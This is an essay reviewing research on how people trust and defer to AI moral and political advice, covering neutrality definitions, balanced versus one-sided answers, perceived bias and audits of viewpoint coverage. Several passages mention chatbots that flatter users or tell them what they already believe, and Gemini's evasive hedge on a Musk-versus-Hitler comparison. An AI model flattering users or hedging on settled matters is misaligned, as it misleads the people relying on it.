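If people trust AI advisors less, they might also ignore their advice more. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this with everyday problems. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. The 189 participants read advice written by GPT-4o that favored either the selfish or the generous choice. The researchers told some of them that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a philosopher the researchers had invented.

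Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale. Selfish advice moved their answers about 13 points towards the selfish choice compared with generous advice, and it made no detectable difference whether the advice was attributed to a philosopher or to ChatGPT. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, by 57.6 to 51.1 out of 100, and as more trustworthy when the advice was generous. The content of the advice affected these ratings far more than its source did. Advisors who recommended the generous choice scored 73.0 for reliability, compared with 34.7 for those who recommended the selfish one.

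A sample of 189 is too small to show that the two advisors were equally persuasive. The reported figures are compatible with one advisor moving people about ten points more than the other, a difference nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) provides better evidence, from 6,896 people in 12 countries. They too trusted human advisors more, especially when the advice was utilitarian, but they still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice. They adjusted more when the advice was deontological, so the type of moral reasoning can affect an advisor's influence as well as people's trust in it. Wolff's doctoral dissertation, which includes four studies, also found no meaningful difference in persuasiveness between AI and human advice.

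Landes and colleagues' second experiment separated trust from influence more sharply. Its 490 participants asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about two problems of their choice. Half got sensible answers and the rest got useless ones, such as a suggestion to try daily interpretive dance when teammates were not doing their share. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the sensible version at 38 and the useless version at −33. Both versions then gave the same reasonable advice on a moral problem, which was either selfish or generous. The gap between people's answers after selfish and after generous advice was about 24 points with the sensible version and about 29 with the useless one. The difference between the two gaps could easily be chance, but there is no sign that a bad record made the advice less persuasive.

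### Why stated trust and influence differ

The gap between trust and influence is partly explained by what each measures. People rate their trust in the advisor, but they change their minds in response to a particular piece of advice. It can be rational to accept a good argument from a source one distrusts, so the gap would not be a concern if people had changed their minds because of the arguments.

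Landes and colleagues gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops might become sentient and resent a low price. Advice with no reasons moved people about seven points towards the selfish choice, and advice with good reasons did not move them significantly further. Advice with absurd reasons moved them about seven points the other way. The researchers conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if nothing is obviously wrong. In a study of a life-and-death dilemma, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's advice was as influential without a justification as with one.

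This is plausible, but the laptop problem is a weak test of whether reasons matter. Everyone can see that $300 is more than $200, so explaining the advantages of selling online tells people little they didn't know. Reasons might matter more in a decision about chemotherapy, where an advisor could mention a side effect or family need the patient had overlooked. Wolff found that people were more likely to revise a decision when they thought the advice was helpful, which suggests its content has some influence.

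People may also be poor judges of what influences them. In the same experiment, participants who saw good reasons said the advice had made them rethink their answer more than those who saw none did, but their answers had not shifted significantly more. Most participants said the AI had not affected their answer. People might also be less likely to notice an AI's influence when they agree with it, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons (2026)*, a study of how people choose among AI advisors, cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

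Finally, moving a marker on a screen carries no risk for participants, so it involves little trust in the strict sense. Someone who says they distrust AI and then shifts ten points towards its advice about a stranger's laptop may not be inconsistent. With their own money or health at risk, the same person might ignore the advice or follow it just as readily, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

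### Three months with a robot

The most realistic study of moral advice, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), followed 62 American cadets in a military training course. Each cadet spent three months working with an assistant on simulated command tasks, such as checking targets and analyzing threats. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

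At the end, the cadets were given an imaginary war and five options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. At one extreme, all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live, with about six million deaths in total. At the other, all the civilians would die and the total would be four million. The cadets made a choice and then got written advice from their assistant to minimize total deaths. About half changed their answer, 20 of the 41 with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human one. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

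The assistant then gave the opposite advice, which was to minimize civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended with their original answer, and most of the rest were more protective of civilians than before.

Some cadets advised by the robot objected in principle to its role. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Still, cadets changed their answers after the robot's advice about as often as after the human's. After the assistant reversed its advice, the share of cadets who mentioned trusting it fell from 18 to 9 percent. The reversal may have made the assistant less credible, or cadets may have had other reasons to give because the new advice was closer to what they already believed.

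It is hard to say how much of this was persuasion. No group answered the question three times without advice, and cadets on a course might have thought they were supposed to respond to each new message. The advice to minimize total deaths also always came first, so the study can't separate the appeal of protecting civilians from the advantage of coming last. Tossell and colleagues recommend that AI advisors present competing values together rather than one at a time. That seems sensible, since it would at least prevent the latest message from having an advantage because of its position, but they did not test it.

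### Applying rules rather than making decisions

People's dislike of moral machines may depend on what the machines are asked to do. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish moral decision-making from moral compliance, which means upholding rules that others have already set. Their example is a clothing company that has committed to avoiding forced labor. An AI that checks suppliers' records against that commitment applies the rule to each case and keeps a record for auditors, but does not decide whether forced labor is wrong.

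Across five studies, people rated AI more favorably than humans in this kind of role. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the preference to a belief that AI lacks the ulterior motives people often suspect in humans. For example, a human inspector might take a bribe or want to please the sales department, but a program doesn't benefit from money or status.

This reasoning is only half right. Even if an AI inspector has no motives of its own, the company that owns it does, and can set it to overlook certain suppliers, just as the assistant in the earlier example favors hotels that pay its developer. People who trust the inspector because it has no motives may forget to ask about its owner's motives.

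The boundary between the two roles is also less clear than the studies suggest. A hospital might tell an AI to make sure staff respect patients' wishes, which sounds like compliance. But if a patient refused treatment last month and is now confused and asking for it, the AI would have to decide which wish counts. In many of the hard cases in medicine and law, everyone agrees on the rule but disagrees about what it requires.

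An artificial moral advisor that works from the user's own principles could be presented as applying rules the user has chosen rather than passing judgment, which may make people less averse to it. Patients who would not let a machine decide how they should die might accept a message from it such as "you told me that comfort comes first, and this treatment would mean three weeks in hospital". Nobody seems to have tested this, and the description would be misleading if the system had to interpret the patient's principles heavily to reach an answer.

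### From one moral view to several

Experiments with single-principle advisors give some idea of how people would react to each view in an answer that includes several, but not how they would react to the whole answer. In the trust games, utilitarian players rated a like-minded partner 1.22 points higher than an opposing one. If trust in an advisor that presented both views were the average of people's reactions to each, a utilitarian would rate it 0.61 points below an advisor who agreed with them. The fairness prediction implies a smaller loss, or even a gain. A larger loss would suggest that hearing the opposing view lowers people's trust more than hearing their own view raises it.

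The findings on consistency are just as hard to extend to AI that presents more than one ethical viewpoint. An advisor that gives both the utilitarian and the deontological case on every question is consistent in its method. People might trust it for that, as they trusted the advisor who never wavered, or they might see it as unwilling to commit.

One result favors including several views. In Myers and Everett's second study, people penalized human advisors more than AI ones for recommending harm for the greater good, once the analysis controlled for agreement. Myers and Everett suggest that AI could therefore raise morally serious options that a human advisor would avoid mentioning for fear of seeming callous. An oncologist may hesitate to say that a costly drug would do more good for another patient, and an AI might lose less trust by including that view among others. The 12-country study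 makes this less certain, because its participants preferred human advisors more strongly when the advice was utilitarian.

The research on deference also raises the question of what people do when an answer makes no recommendation. If they mostly follow a recommendation because it is a recommendation, such an answer gives them nothing to defer to. They might then weigh the reasons themselves, which Landes and colleagues regard as the right way to use moral advice, or they might ask the chatbot which view it prefers and follow that.

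## Experiments on answers that present several viewpoints

Experiments with advisors who argue from a single principle give only indirect evidence of how people would react to an answer that contains several. Some researchers have tested such answers directly, mostly on political questions such as abortion and gun control. People disagree about these questions for much the same reasons that they disagree about assisted dying, though the questions aren't requests for personal advice. In the largest experiment, reported in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans gave 208,152 ratings to AI answers on 20 contested issues.

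### Neutrality as equal approval

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, partly because people judge it subjectively and partly because training data contain biases. They think developers can still approximate it. Stray and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by defining neutrality in terms of people's reactions. They consider an answer neutral when it wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping the two sides' approval equal, a standard they call maximum equal approval.

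For a question x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the average approval from each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other answer scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The neutral answer y* is then

y* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, over all y in P(x),

which means the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides.

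Without the frontier, the definition would allow answers that everyone dislikes. A chatbot that refused to discuss abortion might annoy both sides equally and so have an approval gap of zero, even though many other answers would please both sides more. On the frontier, an answer can gain approval from one side only by losing it from the other. If the frontier has no breaks and includes answers that favor each side, exactly one point on it has equal approval from both sides. In practice, researchers can only choose among the answers they have tested.

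*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2025) describes an earlier version of this test, based on whether people would say an answer "fairly includes their perspective". Approval is a stricter test, because someone might agree that an answer describes their view fairly and still object to what it says about the other side.

Stray and colleagues justify their definition of neutrality by its purpose. They compare AI systems to mediators, who stay neutral so that both sides keep trusting the process, and think society benefits from having some AI systems that opponents can all trust. They also appeal to Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Someone who didn't know their own view on abortion would have no reason to want a chatbot that favored one side.

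One objection is that treating two sides equally can preserve an unjust balance of power between them. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule helps small groups, because a side with 10 percent of the population counts as much as a side with 90 percent. That is a good reply when the weaker group is also the smaller one, but sometimes the smaller group has more power.

The definition also requires someone to decide what the sides are. For issues with more than two sides, Stray and colleagues suggest a statistical method that finds clusters of opinion and includes a view when enough people hold it. This gives developers less discretion. But like Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer, it could include a common prejudice, and it could leave out a well-argued minority view.

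### What people approved of

For each issue, the researchers took ten questions from Reddit posts and lightly edited them. The questions ranged from neutral to loaded, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" The researchers collected eight answers to each question. Five were the ordinary responses of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length and ended with the trade-offs. The researchers put each side first in half of the balanced answers to cancel out any advantage of coming first.

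Participants stated their own position on four issues and read one randomly chosen answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 means agreeing.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
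|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude's ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

"Conservative" and "liberal" here describe positions on an issue. A participant could be conservative on guns and liberal on taxes, and most took a mixture of positions across their four issues.

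The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than three. Equal approval alone isn't enough. Grok's answers, for example, pleased both sides about equally, but less than the balanced answers did.

People gave the highest ratings to answers that took their side, as the shared-values prediction implies and as *When AI is (not) in your camp* also reports for trust in chatbots with a political leaning. But they rated balanced answers only 0.06 lower. If people had simply averaged their reactions to the two halves of a balanced answer, conservatives would have given it about 0.61 and liberals about 0.62, roughly 0.14 below an answer on their own side and more than twice the actual gap. People seem to give some credit for balance itself, or at least to mind an opposing argument less when their own appears beside it.

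Two of the seven statements were about the AI rather than its answer. Participants rated how much they agreed that they could trust the AI and that they would turn to it again. They agreed with these statements less than with those about the answer, but the balanced version still averaged above 0.60 with both sides on trust and on future use. These ratings correlated strongly with approval, so Stray and colleagues conclude that aiming for equal approval also builds trust on both sides.

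This is encouraging, but participants had read only about 150 words in reply to a stranger's question, and they had nothing at stake. Their ratings of all seven statements also tended to rise and fall together, so the trust ratings may partly reflect how much they liked the answer overall, a problem the MDMT shares.

Agreement with "This AI response is fair" was at most 2 percent lower for balanced answers than for answers that took the reader's side. So people thought an answer that left out opposing views was at least as fair as one that included them. A high fairness rating is therefore poor evidence that a system is even-handed, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment with flattering chatbots.

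### One answer for everyone or one for each side

Suppose a public health service has to give all its users the same answer, and p is the share of them on the conservative side. Using the experiment's average scores, overall approval is

- 0.74p + 0.48(1 − p) for the conservative answer
- 0.68p + 0.69(1 − p) for the balanced answer

The two are equal when p = 0.21/0.27, or about 78 percent. The same calculation for the liberal answer also gives 78 percent. A one-sided answer therefore gets more total approval only when more than about 78 percent of users are on that side. The threshold was two-thirds with the invented ratings for the cancer patients' hospital, so these real scores favor balance more strongly.

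A public service might reasonably keep the balanced answer even above the threshold. If 90 percent of its users were conservative, switching to the conservative answer would raise average approval from about 0.68 to 0.71 but lower approval among the other 10 percent from 0.69 to 0.48. Those users also pay for the service and may have no alternative.

A company that can tailor its answers could give each user their own side's answer, which conservatives rate 0.74 and liberals 0.75. Both groups rate the balanced answer lower, so a company that cares only about approval has a reason to personalize. The advantage is only 0.06, though, and depends on guessing people's views correctly. With equal numbers on each side, a company that guessed wrong more than about 22 percent of the time would get lower average ratings than one that gave everybody the balanced answer. Party membership would be an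 unreliable guide, since so many people hold a mixture of views, but users often reveal their opinion in the question, as whoever asked about affirmative action probably did.

The experiment may understate how attractive personalized answers can be. The researchers told GPT to present each side's arguments as plain facts, and a company could design subtler answers that agreed with users while conceding a point or two to the other side. But participants judged single answers, and people who used a system for months might notice that it always agreed with them.

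The political economist Andrew Hall has suggested that companies could offer separate models for different political outlooks. He sees an advantage in this because people would have a choice and no company would seem to dictate values to everyone (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). But he also asks whether it would be good for people to have an AI that "only tells you things you already believe".

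### Where balance costs more

The loss averaged 0.06 but varied widely between issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the liberal one. Both balanced answers gave the sides equal space, so Stray and colleagues attribute the drops to people disapproving of the other side being included at all.

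This changes the public service's calculation. A one-sided answer beats a balanced one when the share of users on its side exceeds a threshold, which is the other side's gain from balance divided by the sum of that gain and the favoured side's loss. With the average figures, the threshold is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.06), or about 78%. If conservatives' loss on an issue were 0.20 and liberals' gain were still 0.21, the conservative answer would beat the balanced one once just over half of users were conservative. Balanced answers from a hospital chatbot about abortion or assisted dying may therefore be much less popular than the average figures imply. The hospital shouldn't necessarily abandon them, since it has other reasons to tell patients about all their lawful options.

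Someone who thinks abortion is the killing of a child may feel that setting out the case for it treats a grave wrong as a matter of taste. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". A longer or better-written summary of the other side's case wouldn't satisfy people who don't think that case deserves a hearing.

Explicit complaints about false balance were rare, however. Participants strongly disliked only 4 percent of the balanced answers, compared with 14 percent of the one-sided answers and 7 percent of the ordinary ones. An AI model that sorted their comments found complaints about false balance in 10 percent of the cases where people strongly disliked a balanced answer. If participants saw each kind of answer equally often, that is roughly 15 complaints about some 3,700 balanced answers. Other participants may have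 had the same objection but given the answer a middling score.

A more common complaint, made in 45 percent of the strongly negative cases, was that the balanced answers were one-sided. Stray and colleagues had expected some of this because of the "hostile media effect", the tendency of people with strong opinions to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. The effect suggests that no balanced design will seem balanced to everyone. Critics also called the balanced answers unclear in 20 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for the ordinary answers.

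Of the comments from people who liked a balanced answer, 66 percent praised its balance and 40 percent praised its impartiality even when it disagreed with them. Only 9 percent praised it for taking a reasoned position, compared with 20 percent for ordinary answers. A cancer patient who wants a recommendation might miss having a reasoned position.

Participants also approved less of answers to politically or emotionally charged questions, especially the chatbots' ordinary answers. Someone who asks an angry question may want the chatbot to acknowledge the anger before it sets out both sides. Tests that use only calm, survey-style questions therefore tend to overstate how well chatbots handle disagreement.

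### Telling a chatbot to be neutral

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had already studied whether a simple instruction could make chatbots more neutral. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reported the results, based on 180,126 judgments by 10,007 Americans who compared the models' answers. According to Harrison, people thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, though Republicans saw more of it.

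One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba supported abolition on the grounds that "human life is always valuable" and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. People judged it left-leaning. After the researchers instructed a Google model to be neutral, its answer included strong arguments from both sides and described the states as still divided.

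With the neutrality instruction, people saw less slant in the answers, rated them higher in quality and were more likely to trust them. Perceived slant fell most noticeably among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. This fits the later results from Stray and colleagues, whose scores imply that replacing GPT's ordinary answer with the balanced one would raise approval on the conservative side from 0.60 to 0.68 and lower it on the liberal side from 0.72 to 0.69. Balance mostly helps with people who think the ordinary system is against them, and it may slightly lower approval among those who already like it.

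In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a later round of the research, on models released by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they saw as unslanted higher in quality than answers they saw as favoring either party. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole want neutral rather than sycophantic answers to contentious political questions.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The same people judged both slant and quality, so some may have called an answer unslanted because they agreed with it. The questions also didn't reveal the user's opinion, so the chatbots couldn't tailor their answers to it. The comparison between models with and without the neutrality instruction is more convincing, because the researchers changed the answers. But it compares neutral answers only with a chatbot's usual ones, not with answers written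 to agree with each user.

### Liberal, moderate and conservative chatbots

*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots (2025)* describes a small experiment that included chatbots that agreed with participants. The researchers set up versions of GPT-4o to express liberal, moderate or conservative views, and showed participants screenshots of their answers on six topics, including abortion and healthcare. Half the answers cited sources. Participants rated each chatbot on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), which separates moral trust from performance trust. The main analysis covered the 66 participants who called themselves liberal or conservative.

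The table gives the increase in trust, in points on a seven-point scale, compared with a chatbot that challenged the participant's beliefs.

| Chatbot | Moral trust | Performance trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the participant | +0.97 | +0.55 |
| Moderate | +0.85 | +0.56 |

People trusted the moderate chatbot about as much as one that agreed with them, and citations did not significantly affect either moral trust or performance trust. Disagreement damaged moral trust more than performance trust, possibly because people treat a political answer as evidence of the chatbot's values. It still affected performance trust, much as it affected ratings of competence in Eder and colleagues' experiment.

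This result doesn't clearly show that people trust balanced answers, because the moderate chatbot wasn't designed to present both sides. The researchers had told it to answer as an independent with moderate beliefs, and moderates have views of their own. A moderate might favor legal abortion with a time limit, whereas a balanced answer would set out the case for and against it. People may have trusted the moderate chatbot because its opinions were fairly close to theirs, which would support the shared-values prediction rather than the fairness one. The sample was also too small to show that people trusted the two chatbots equally, and it left out participants who called themselves moderates.

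### When people think a chatbot is on the other side

A chatbot's reputation can also affect how people respond to it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

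Before the conversation, some participants saw no message, and others read that AI has biases that its developers try to correct. The rest read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this last warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump (for Democrats) or Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans).

| Warning | Average drop in agreement with the mistaken belief (0 to 4 scale) |
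|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Biased towards the other party | 0.93 |
| Same, with Altman's supposed politics | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent and the weaker one by 23 percent. Without a warning, 34 percent of people abandoned the mistaken belief entirely or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22 percent after the stronger warning. Both warnings also reduced persuasion compared with the message about bias in general, so the reduction apparently came from the idea that ChatGPT favored the other party. The warnings' effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, although Republicans were more likely to suspect a hostile bias without being told.

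People who saw the stronger warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as people defending their political side. The warning also reduced willingness to use AI this way again by 0.20 standard deviations, and general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10.

This is almost the reverse of what Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues found for warnings about flattery, which lowered trust in a chatbot without clearly changing how much the chatbot influenced people. People seem better at resisting an AI they think is working against them than one they think is trying to please them. But the experiments also differed in subject and design, so the comparison is only suggestive.

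The result suggests that balanced answers may not protect a system from distrust of its makers. Even if a health service's answers were balanced, it could lose much of its influence with one group if a politician told that group the system was biased. However, the experiment didn't test a balanced chatbot. One that visibly included the reader's own view might keep more influence after such an accusation than one that argued against that view.

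The warnings also made people less likely to accept what most economists believe. Patients could similarly reject accurate survival figures from a hospital AI because they distrusted its developer's politics. Still, even with the stronger warning, conversations with ChatGPT retained 72 percent of their persuasive effect.

### A balanced news chatbot and conspiracy believers

People who believe in conspiracy theories often distrust mainstream sources, so they might not trust an AI that presents mainstream views. *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Infobot, a chatbot that offered eight news headlines about climate change. Four supported the mainstream view and four opposed it, including two that described secret plots by powerful people. Participants chose at least four headlines, read a summary of each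 article and rated Infobot.

The first study compared 84 people who believed in many kinds of conspiracy with 93 who believed in few. The second compared 23 people who believed in conspiracies about climate change with 35 who did not. Both found that the believers trusted Infobot more:

| Study | Trust among believers (1 to 7) | Trust among others (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| General conspiracy beliefs (177 people) | 5.48 | 4.39 |
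| Climate conspiracy beliefs (58 people) | 5.54 | 4.54 |

The believers also said they were more likely to use such a chatbot again. Dubey and colleagues suggest that the believers think mainstream media leave out their views, and so welcomed a source that took those views seriously.

That may be right, but neither study can show that balance caused the trust, because neither tested an unbalanced chatbot for comparison. Everyone used the same balanced chatbot and read instructions saying that news chatbots present "a balanced selection of news items". Conspiracy believers might have trusted a chatbot that offered only mainstream articles just as much, or one that offered only alternative articles even more.

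The two groups also differed in age. In the first study, about half of the believers were between 26 and 40, compared with about 17 percent of the others, and younger people may like chatbots more. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. They would score high on both conspiracy belief and trust, which could produce part of the difference in trust regardless of how Infobot answered.

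People who trusted Infobot didn't necessarily read both sides carefully, either. In the first study, believers and non-believers chose a similar mix of articles, but believers spent less time on three of the four mainstream ones. They averaged 23 seconds on one of these, compared with 52 for non-believers. Believers also spent less time on one of the alternative articles, so they may have been quicker readers or less interested in general. But presenting several views can't broaden people's outlook if they skim the ones they reject.

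Perceived usefulness was more strongly associated with a favorable attitude to Infobot than trust was, with standardized coefficients of 0.64 versus 0.35 in the first study and 0.80 versus 0.40 in the second. People may therefore be reluctant to adopt a balanced system that they trust but don't find useful. This evidence concerns intentions, and nobody observed whether participants went on to use such a chatbot.

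### Balance on settled facts

Infobot's balance is also a questionable way to inform people, because climate scientists don't seriously dispute that humans are warming the planet. Giving four articles to each side could make the science look evenly divided. Shreya Dubey made this point in an interview for *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026), saying that balance on issues like climate change "is not a neutral act in itself". The balance that may have made Infobot acceptable to conspiracy believers could also lend credibility to misinformation. Trust gained this way is not calibrated, because it rests on a quality that makes the chatbot less accurate.

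Stray and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by studying questions of value, such as whether people favor a carbon tax, rather than whether the climate is changing. They also hope that equal approval will encourage accuracy, because each side can object when an answer contains misleading arguments for the other. This is untested and seems doubtful where one side sincerely believes something false. If many parents think vaccines cause autism, they will disapprove of an answer that says otherwise, and the answer with the highest equal approval may hedge. Stray and colleagues reply that most factual disputes are really about which sources to believe. That helps explain why people disagree, but it doesn't make the sources equally reliable.

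Hedging can also do harm. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models (2026)*, AI fact-checkers judged whether news headlines were true. People generally trusted a headline less when the AI called it unverifiable, whether the headline was true or false, although the drop wasn't always statistically significant. If the same applies to medicine, a chatbot that declines to say whether an effective treatment works could discourage patients from having it.

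Hall thinks AI systems should present the main perspectives when a question depends on competing values or the evidence is mixed, and state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a failure to do this in February 2024, when someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide. That comparison is partly a moral judgment, so the line between facts and values isn't the only one that matters. Harrison reports that Hall wants companies to decide which values are non-negotiable, and warns that a neutral tone can itself favor the status quo.

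Many questions about treatment, law and money involve both evidence and values. For the cancer patients, the survival figures with and without chemotherapy are matters of evidence, but the choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one depends on what they value. A system could state the figures plainly, with their uncertainty, and then set out the reasons for each choice. Giving equal room to the claim that a special diet cures the cancer would mislead them. However, some patients may take even plain statements of fact as a sign of bias, a possibility that Hall and colleagues planned to test.

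## Audits of how many viewpoints chatbots represent

People often rate one-sided answers as fair, so their ratings can't show whether a chatbot covers the range of opinion on a question. Audits come closer because researchers compare the chatbot's answers with a record of what people think.

### Counting the views in an answer

The most detailed audit turns Overton pluralism into a number, the OvertonScore. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, calculated it for eight models: GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemma 3-27B from Google, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, and V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Apart from Llama 4 Maverick, these are all older than the models Stray and colleagues tested. The audit had four steps:

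1. The researchers chose 60 questions on which people disagree, 15 about politics and 45 about matters such as work, religion and family.
2. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person took three questions, wrote down their own view, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented it.
3. Participants also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint.
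4. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4, which meant "mostly represented".

For a model M and a question x,

coverage(M, x) = viewpoints the answer covers / viewpoints the algorithm found

The OvertonScore is the model's average coverage over all the questions. Suppose 60 people consider assisted dying and fall into five groups:

| Viewpoint | People | Average rating of the answer | Covered |
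|---|---|---|---|
| A competent dying adult may choose it | 27 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Only with strict safeguards | 15 | 4.1 | Yes |
| A doctor must never end a life | 9 | 3.7 | No |
| It would put pressure on disabled people | 6 | 3.2 | No |
| Allow it for anyone who suffers unbearably | 3 | 2.5 | No |

The answer covers two viewpoints out of five, so it scores 0.4. A weighted version of the score counts people instead of viewpoints, which gives 42/60, or 0.7. If the cutoff were an average of 3.7, the answer would also cover the third viewpoint and score 0.6. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried cutoffs from 3.6 to 4, and the same three models scored highest each time.

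A strength of this design is that participants judge only whether the answer includes their own view, which they know better than anyone else. Every group also reads the same answer, so a model can't do well by agreeing with one side.

Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. DeepSeek V3 had the highest score and Gemma the lowest, but only Gemma's differed clearly from the average. If a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight models included it, the score would be 0.69, so someone who consulted all eight would still miss almost a third of the viewpoints. On gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints, of which o4-mini covered two and the other seven models covered none.

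These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. A group with an average rating of 3.9 counts the same as one with an average of 1, so a low score shows that people didn't feel mostly represented, not that the answer left out their view. Majorities often didn't feel mostly represented either. Answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have a weighted score of 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models.

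Some of the "viewpoints" are also held by very few people. About 60 people answered each question, and on one about gay conversion therapy the algorithm divided them into 13 groups. Claude covered only two of these groups, which gave it a score of 0.15, but those two contained 82 percent of the participants. The other 11 had about one person each. It isn't obvious that a chatbot should represent every person who votes unusually, so the weighted score seems the better guide on questions like this.

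Coverage also differs from neutrality. Seven of the models and the 15 political questions had also appeared in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of perceived slant. The models that seemed less slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and coverage. With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but the link is plausible because a bland centrist answer can avoid offending either party without expressing what anyone believes.

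To assess newer models without recruiting more people, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would rate them. On the political questions, the predicted scores were 0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 0.36 for the older o4-mini, so newer models don't necessarily cover more viewpoints. The predictions are rough, though, and overestimated Claude's score by 0.10 in a check against real ratings.

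### Coverage and validity

A chatbot could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani, in their October 2026 survey of the field, therefore pair coverage with a second measure, validity. Let O_H be the set of views that people support or consider defensible, and O_M the set of views in the model's answer. Then

coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

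validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

where the vertical bars count the views in a set and O_M ∩ O_H is the set of views that appear in both.

Suppose people hold five views on assisted dying. A chatbot that lists eight views, including four of those five, has a coverage of 4/5, or 0.8, and a validity of 4/8, or 0.5. A chatbot that lists only two of the five has a coverage of 0.4 and a validity of 1. The OvertonScore measures only coverage, so the first chatbot would score higher, even though four of the views it lists are ones nobody holds. A patient who read that list might think the question is more confused than it is.

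Chatbots may pad the number of viewpoints they present. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from online debates and Reddit discussions, found that models tend to overestimate how many viewpoints there are. Wu and Bodhwani also warn against counting paraphrases of one position as separate views.

Neither measure identifies the missing views, and *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticizes existing coverage studies for not reporting them. Which views are missing matters for trust. If one hospital's chatbot left out the religious objection to assisted dying and another's left out the objection from disabled people, both could score 0.8 for coverage, but they would alienate different patients. The wording of the request can also change the score. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found that models vary widely in how much prompting affects the diversity of their answers,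 so a score describes a model under particular instructions.

### Accepting a view and leaving it alone

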